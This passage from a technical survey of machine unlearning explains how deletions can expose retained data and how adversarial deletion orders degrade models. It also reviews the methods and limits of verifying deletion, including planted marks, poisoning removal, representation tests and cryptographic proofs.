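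An exact median is a poor choice for private data anyway, so Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that is safe to carry out once. The dataset contains secret records and some placeholders, and the task is to answer a block of counting questions about the secret records. The approximate number of placeholders determines which block. A differentially private algorithm can do this accurately for a single release. But an attacker who owns the placeholders, which can be a tiny fraction of the dataset, can delete them one at a time, and each retrained release answers more questions. Unless the answers have very large errors, together they are enough to reconstruct nearly all the secret records. Cohen and colleagues designed the task to allow this attack, so the result shows what the retraining standard permits but doesn't measure how much a typical classifier leaks.

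Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, under which it should be possible to simulate all later releases from the first release and the deleted records alone, so that deletions reveal nothing further about anyone else. A noisy total meets this standard if the operator subtracts each departing person's number from the total already published. Anyone who compares the totals before and after a deletion learns the departing person's number, and their standard leaves it to that person to accept this risk.

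Removing some people's data from a neural network's training set can measurably increase the privacy risk to the people whose data remain. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ran a membership-inference test on CIFAR-10 and removed the 5,000 training images that were easiest to detect. Before the removal, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the test detected 1.5% of all the training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. After retraining on those 45,000, it detected 0.6% of them. Removing 5,000 random images had no such effect.

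The likely reason is that an unusual image is less conspicuous when the data contain similar, even more unusual ones. For one image, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the test's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker could use deletion requests in this way to expose a particular person.

A person may therefore decide not to request deletion because a test can't detect their data, and then become detectable after other people have their data deleted. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on re-identification tests under European data-protection guidelines, also raises the concern that safe-looking results may not hold once the data change.

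Approximate updates can expose the retained data too, as the U-LiRA results showed. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* found the same effect with five unlearning algorithms. An attack that used the outputs of both the old and new models was up to 12% more accurate than one that didn't. *Dual-View Inference Attack* points out that people who request deletion usually have access to both models, so they could carry out such an attack.

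### Which deletions experiments test

Most experiments delete randomly chosen examples. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe two ways real requests may differ from random ones. Requests are adaptive if people respond to updated models, and collective if people act on knowledge of one another's data, as members of an authors' guild might when they vote to leave together.

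A simple case shows why collective requests can do more damage. A model memorises the labels of two equally common kinds of example, and its accuracy falls only when every example of one kind is gone. The requesters may delete as many examples as each kind has on average. They succeed about 75% of the time if they can count the examples and start with whichever kind happens to have fewer, compared with half the time if they have to guess.

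Cianfarani and Cohen also trained image classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of them in nine batches, retraining after each. They compared random deletion requests with requests to delete the most valuable images first. They measured value with an approximation of the Shapley value, which is the average gain in accuracy from adding an image to subsets of the others.

| Order of deletion | Final test accuracy |
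|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| By value, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| By value, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

Since the operator retrained every time, none of this loss comes from faulty unlearning. Someone who compared the final accuracy only with the original model's could easily blame the unlearning method for the loss. Ranking the images only once does little damage, probably because an image becomes more valuable once similar ones are gone. Accuracy fell much less with SCRUB, one of the approximate methods that Hayes and colleagues tested. This isn't necessarily an advantage, because SCRUB starts from the original weights and the accuracy doesn't show how much the deleted images still influenced the model.

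Random requests also rarely include the large groups that need the most noise. In another FEMNIST experiment, Benarroch and colleagues let up to three writers leave in a single request. With 51 steps per request, mean accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 87.2%, but accuracy dropped to about 75% after a large group left and then recovered. With 15 steps, it dropped to about 50%.

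## Planted data, internal comparisons and proofs of computation

In some checks, the tester first plants a signal in the training data, as Benarroch and colleagues did with their planted user. The tester then knows what the model learned from the deleted examples and can measure how much of it remains after the update.

### An injected feature

Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, plant an extra input. It is 1 for the examples they are going to delete and 0 for all the others. The deleted examples all have the same label, so the new input predicts that label perfectly, and a linear classifier gives it a weight w* well above zero. As in the basis-vector regression, retraining with a penalty sets this weight to exactly zero. The test statistic is

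(weight after the update) / w*.

A result of 0 means that the update removed the planted feature completely, and 1 means that it removed none of it.

Izzo and colleagues used the test to compare two fast substitutes for the Newton update. The influence method computes the Hessian on the full data instead of the retained data. Their own method, the projective residual update (PRU), can only add multiples of the deleted inputs to the weights. For linear regression, it gets as close to the retrained weights as this restriction allows. The table shows median results for deleting 100 of 5,000 examples from a logistic regression with 1,000 inputs. A lower p means sparser data.

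| Data | Method | Planted weight remaining | Distance from retrained model remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | Influence | 82% | 85% |
| p = 0.5 | PRU | 71% | 80% |
| p = 0.1 | Influence | 85% | 86% |
| p = 0.1 | PRU | 0% | 24% |
| p = 0.05 | Influence | 84% | 84% |
| p = 0.05 | PRU | 0% | 13% |

At p = 0.1, PRU removed the planted weight entirely but left 24% of the distance from the retrained model. With sparse data, some combination of the deleted inputs points almost exactly along the planted feature, so PRU can cancel that weight. But it can't correct errors at right angles to the deleted inputs, so removing the planted weight is weak evidence that the rest of the deleted examples' influence is gone.

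A small case shows why the influence method does so badly. Suppose the planted input is the model's only input, five deleted examples use it, the loss is half the squared error, and the penalty adds a curvature of 0.1. On the retained data, the gradient is 0.1w and the curvature is 0.1, so a Newton update subtracts all of w. The influence method divides the same gradient by the full-data curvature of 5.1, so it subtracts only about 2% of w.

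An unlearned model's weights can also be close to the retrained weights while the model still retains the planted signal. On 2,100 reviews by 200 Yelp users, the influence method came closer to the retrained weights than PRU did, but it failed to remove the planted signal for larger groups of deleted reviews.

### Marks that users plant themselves

The feature-injection test requires access to the weights. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for people who can only query the model. Before handing over their images, a user marks some of them by setting four randomly chosen pixels to a fixed value, and gives the marked images a label of their choice. The model learns to output that label for any image with the mark.

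After requesting deletion, the user submits n new images with the mark and counts how many get the chosen label. Let p be the probability that an image gets this label if the server ignored the request, and q the probability if the server deleted the data. The count follows a binomial distribution in either case. The user chooses an acceptable probability α of accusing an honest server, which sets the count needed to conclude that the server ignored the request. The user can then calculate β, the probability that a dishonest server escapes detection.

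In the main experiments, 5% of the users marked half of their data. On CIFAR-10, p was 95.7% and q was 7.8%. With 30 queries and α = 0.001, the user accuses the server if at least nine are hits. A server that ignored the request would have a 4 × 10⁻²⁴ probability of producing eight or fewer. On news articles, where the mark consisted of four replaced words, β was 7 × 10⁻¹². The marks lowered the image classifier's ordinary accuracy from 91.0% to 90.5%.

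A server may also apply a defence that searches for such marks and trains the model to ignore them. One defence of this kind lowered p on CIFAR-10 to 75.9%, which still left β at about 10⁻⁷. *TruVRF* (2024) objects that other defences could remove the mark altogether, which would make the test fail. A user can guard against this by measuring the hit rate just before requesting deletion. If the rate is already low, a low rate afterwards does not show that the server unlearned the data.

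These tiny error rates assume that every user has the average p and q. A few users had high hit rates even though their data was never in the training set. Sommer and colleagues think that other users had chosen similar marks and the same label. Such a user would wrongly accuse an honest server, and more queries would not help, because the assumed q is wrong for that user. Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results. On CIFAR-10, pooling cut the chance of missing a server that ignored the requests from 3.8% with one user to less than 0.001% with three.

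The experiments compare data the model was trained on with data it was not trained on, without using any unlearning method. They show that the test can detect a server that deletes nothing, but not what result it would give after a partial removal. Each CIFAR-10 user had about 120 images, so the model learned the same link between four pixels and a label from dozens of images. An approximate update might remove this link but leave the weaker influence of the user's unmarked images.

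### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to harm a model. It may lower the model's overall accuracy or, like the marks above, make the model respond to a trigger. If the operator later finds and deletes the poisoned examples, the harm should disappear.

A simple statistic is the share of the harm that remains. Suppose a trigger works on 95% of test images before the deletion, on 60% after the update and on 10% after retraining. Retraining lowered the rate by 85 percentage points and the update lowered it by only 35, so 59% of the harm remains. The retrained model is needed as a baseline because the operator may have found only some of the poisoned examples. In that case even retraining would leave some harm, which would not be a failure of the unlearning method.

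In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested practical methods for large neural networks in this way. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that earlier evaluations had found the same methods effective at reducing membership inference. They see some signs that unlearning could remove poisoned data without retraining, but conclude that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining.

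*MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning methods worked varied considerably with the type of poisoning attack and its settings. It tested the methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier poisoned with wrong labels or planted triggers, and assumed that the operator had identified the poisoned examples.

If a poisoning effect survives an unlearning update but disappears when the model is retrained without the deleted examples, that is strong evidence that those examples still influence the updated model. It doesn't measure how much influence ordinary examples would keep, because attackers choose poison for its unusually large effect. If the update removes the effect, that is weaker evidence that the examples' influence is gone, because the update may have suppressed one conspicuous behaviour and left other traces of them.

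### Changes inside the network

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and the last layer turns the final list into a prediction. A model that has not changed internally can still pass checks that use only its outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) therefore compares the representations before and after the unlearning update. The auditor needs both models' representations but not their parameters, gradients or training logs. TruVRF compares gradients instead and needs the parameters as well. In the paper's tests, TruVRF took 91 seconds per audit, compared with 4.4 seconds for the new method.

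Four measures describe how the representation of an example has changed:

- Activation route shift measures how far the set of active units, and the set of the most strongly active ones, has changed.
- Representation shift is the cosine distance between the old and new lists of numbers, which depends on their direction and not their length.
- The neighbourhood persistence gap compares the example's ten nearest neighbours in a reference set before and after the update. If six of the ten are the same, the two sets share 6 of 14 distinct neighbours, and the gap is 1 − 6/14 ≈ 0.57.
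- Manifold rank drop measures whether the example has moved away from reference examples with the same label, relative to how close those examples are to one another.

Any further training changes representations throughout the dataset. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose as many retained examples as deleted ones, matched by class when the request covers individual examples, and subtract their average change from that of the deleted examples. A permutation test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance:

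1. Shuffle the labels "deleted" and "retained" among the examples 1,000 times, and recalculate all four differences each time.
2. Express each real difference in standard deviations from its shuffled average.
3. Take the second largest of the four values, so that at least two measures have to support the result.
4. Accept the update if this value is above the 95th percentile of the same statistic in the shuffles.

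Across three image datasets and six methods, including retraining, the test accepted 98.9% of the updates that removed a whole class and 94.9% of those that removed individual examples. Each request for individual examples covered 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 80.6% when requests covered only 1%. The test can't be used for a single deleted point, because with one deleted example and one retained one there are only two ways to assign the labels, so the real assignment can never rank among the most extreme 5%.

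These figures also count an acceptance as correct whenever the operator ran an unlearning method, no matter how much influence remained. For individual examples on CIFAR-10, the test accepted 96.1% of retrained models and 95.4% of models updated with SCRUB. But Hayes and colleagues, using smaller forget sets, could still detect deleted images after SCRUB.

Zhou and colleagues ran several controls on CIFAR-10 to check whether the test reacts to any change at all. The table shows how often the test accepted each model.

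| What the operator did | Class request | Individual examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without any of the requested data | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Retrained without 75% of the requested data | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| Retrained without 25% of the requested data | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Retrained on all the data | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Continued training on all the data | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Unlearned other examples | 2.4% | 6.3% |
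| Trained further on the requested data | 3.2% | 7.1% |

The last row is the most informative. Further training on the requested data changes their representations while strengthening their influence, and the test usually rejected models trained this way, so it does more than detect change. But it accepted most models for which the operator had left a quarter of the requested data in the training set, which would wrongly reassure a person whose record was in that quarter.

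None of the four measures compares the updated model with a retrained one. An accepted update has changed the requested examples' representations more than those of the retained examples, but the change may still be too small or too large. The test could also reject an adequate update, because a typical example may have so little influence that its representation hardly changes even after retraining. This may be why the test does worse on small requests.

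The random seed could matter too. Zhou and colleagues retrained from the original starting weights. Different starting weights could leave the hidden units in a different order, and the first two measures, which compare the models unit by unit, would then show large changes for both deleted and retained examples.

### Proofs that a procedure was run

The representation test assumes that the model the auditor examines is genuine, and it can't establish how the operator produced that model. Thudi and colleagues argued that parameters alone can't prove unlearning. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) therefore has the operator prove that it ran an agreed procedure. The operator uses a SNARK, a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the private data used in the computation.

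The operator and users first agree on the training and unlearning procedures, including the settings and random seed. The operator then publishes hashes, short digital fingerprints, of the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records. It is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash, so the operator can't secretly change the lists later. The protocol continues as follows:

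1. When the operator adds data, it proves that it trained the model on them with the agreed procedure and that none of the new records is on the deleted list.
2. When a user requests deletion, the operator proves that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure and moved the record from the training list to the deleted list.
3. The user receives a separate proof that the record is on the deleted list. No record can be on both lists, so it is no longer on the training list.

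Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that an operator can't delete a record and later add it back without failing verification, provided that the hash function and the SNARK are secure. The guarantee holds only if users, or an auditor they trust, check every later update.

The proof shows that the operator ran the agreed procedure correctly, but not that the procedure removes the record's influence. Suppose the procedure in the one-parameter example moves the weight only halfway from 4 to the retrained value of 2. The operator can still prove that it computed the resulting weight of 3 correctly. Over a series of deletions, the errors from such a procedure can accumulate even though every round has a valid proof.

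The guarantee also applies to a record, not to the information in it. The operator gives each record a unique identifier, so the same photograph under another identifier counts as a different record. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave detecting such copies to future work, since an honest user might own an identical data point. The protocol doesn't prove that the operator uses the updated model to answer queries or has erased the data from storage.

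Generating the proofs takes a lot of computation. The table gives the times for deleting 10 of 100 examples from a linear regression with ten inputs, trained for three passes over the data. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the training steps computed from the deleted points, but not those points' indirect effect on later steps.

| Agreed procedure | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
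| Amnesiac unlearning | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Gradient ascent on the deleted points | 53 s | 20 s |

Retraining is the only one of the three that removes all the influence of the deleted points, but it also takes the longest to prove. The initial training needs its own proof, which took about four and a half minutes for this model and 24 minutes for a neural network with a single hidden layer of four units. Another version of the proof system cuts verification to about a second after a one-time setup of eight minutes, but increases the time to prove training to 34 minutes.

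The time also grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The largest real dataset in the experiments had 554 examples with six inputs each, and proving that a linear regression had been trained on it took 13 minutes and 36 seconds. At the same rate, the proof for a linear regression on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST would take more than four months. Faster proof systems would reduce these times. Operators could instead use trusted hardware, which runs the procedure in a protected part of the processor and signs the result, but users would then have to trust the manufacturer.
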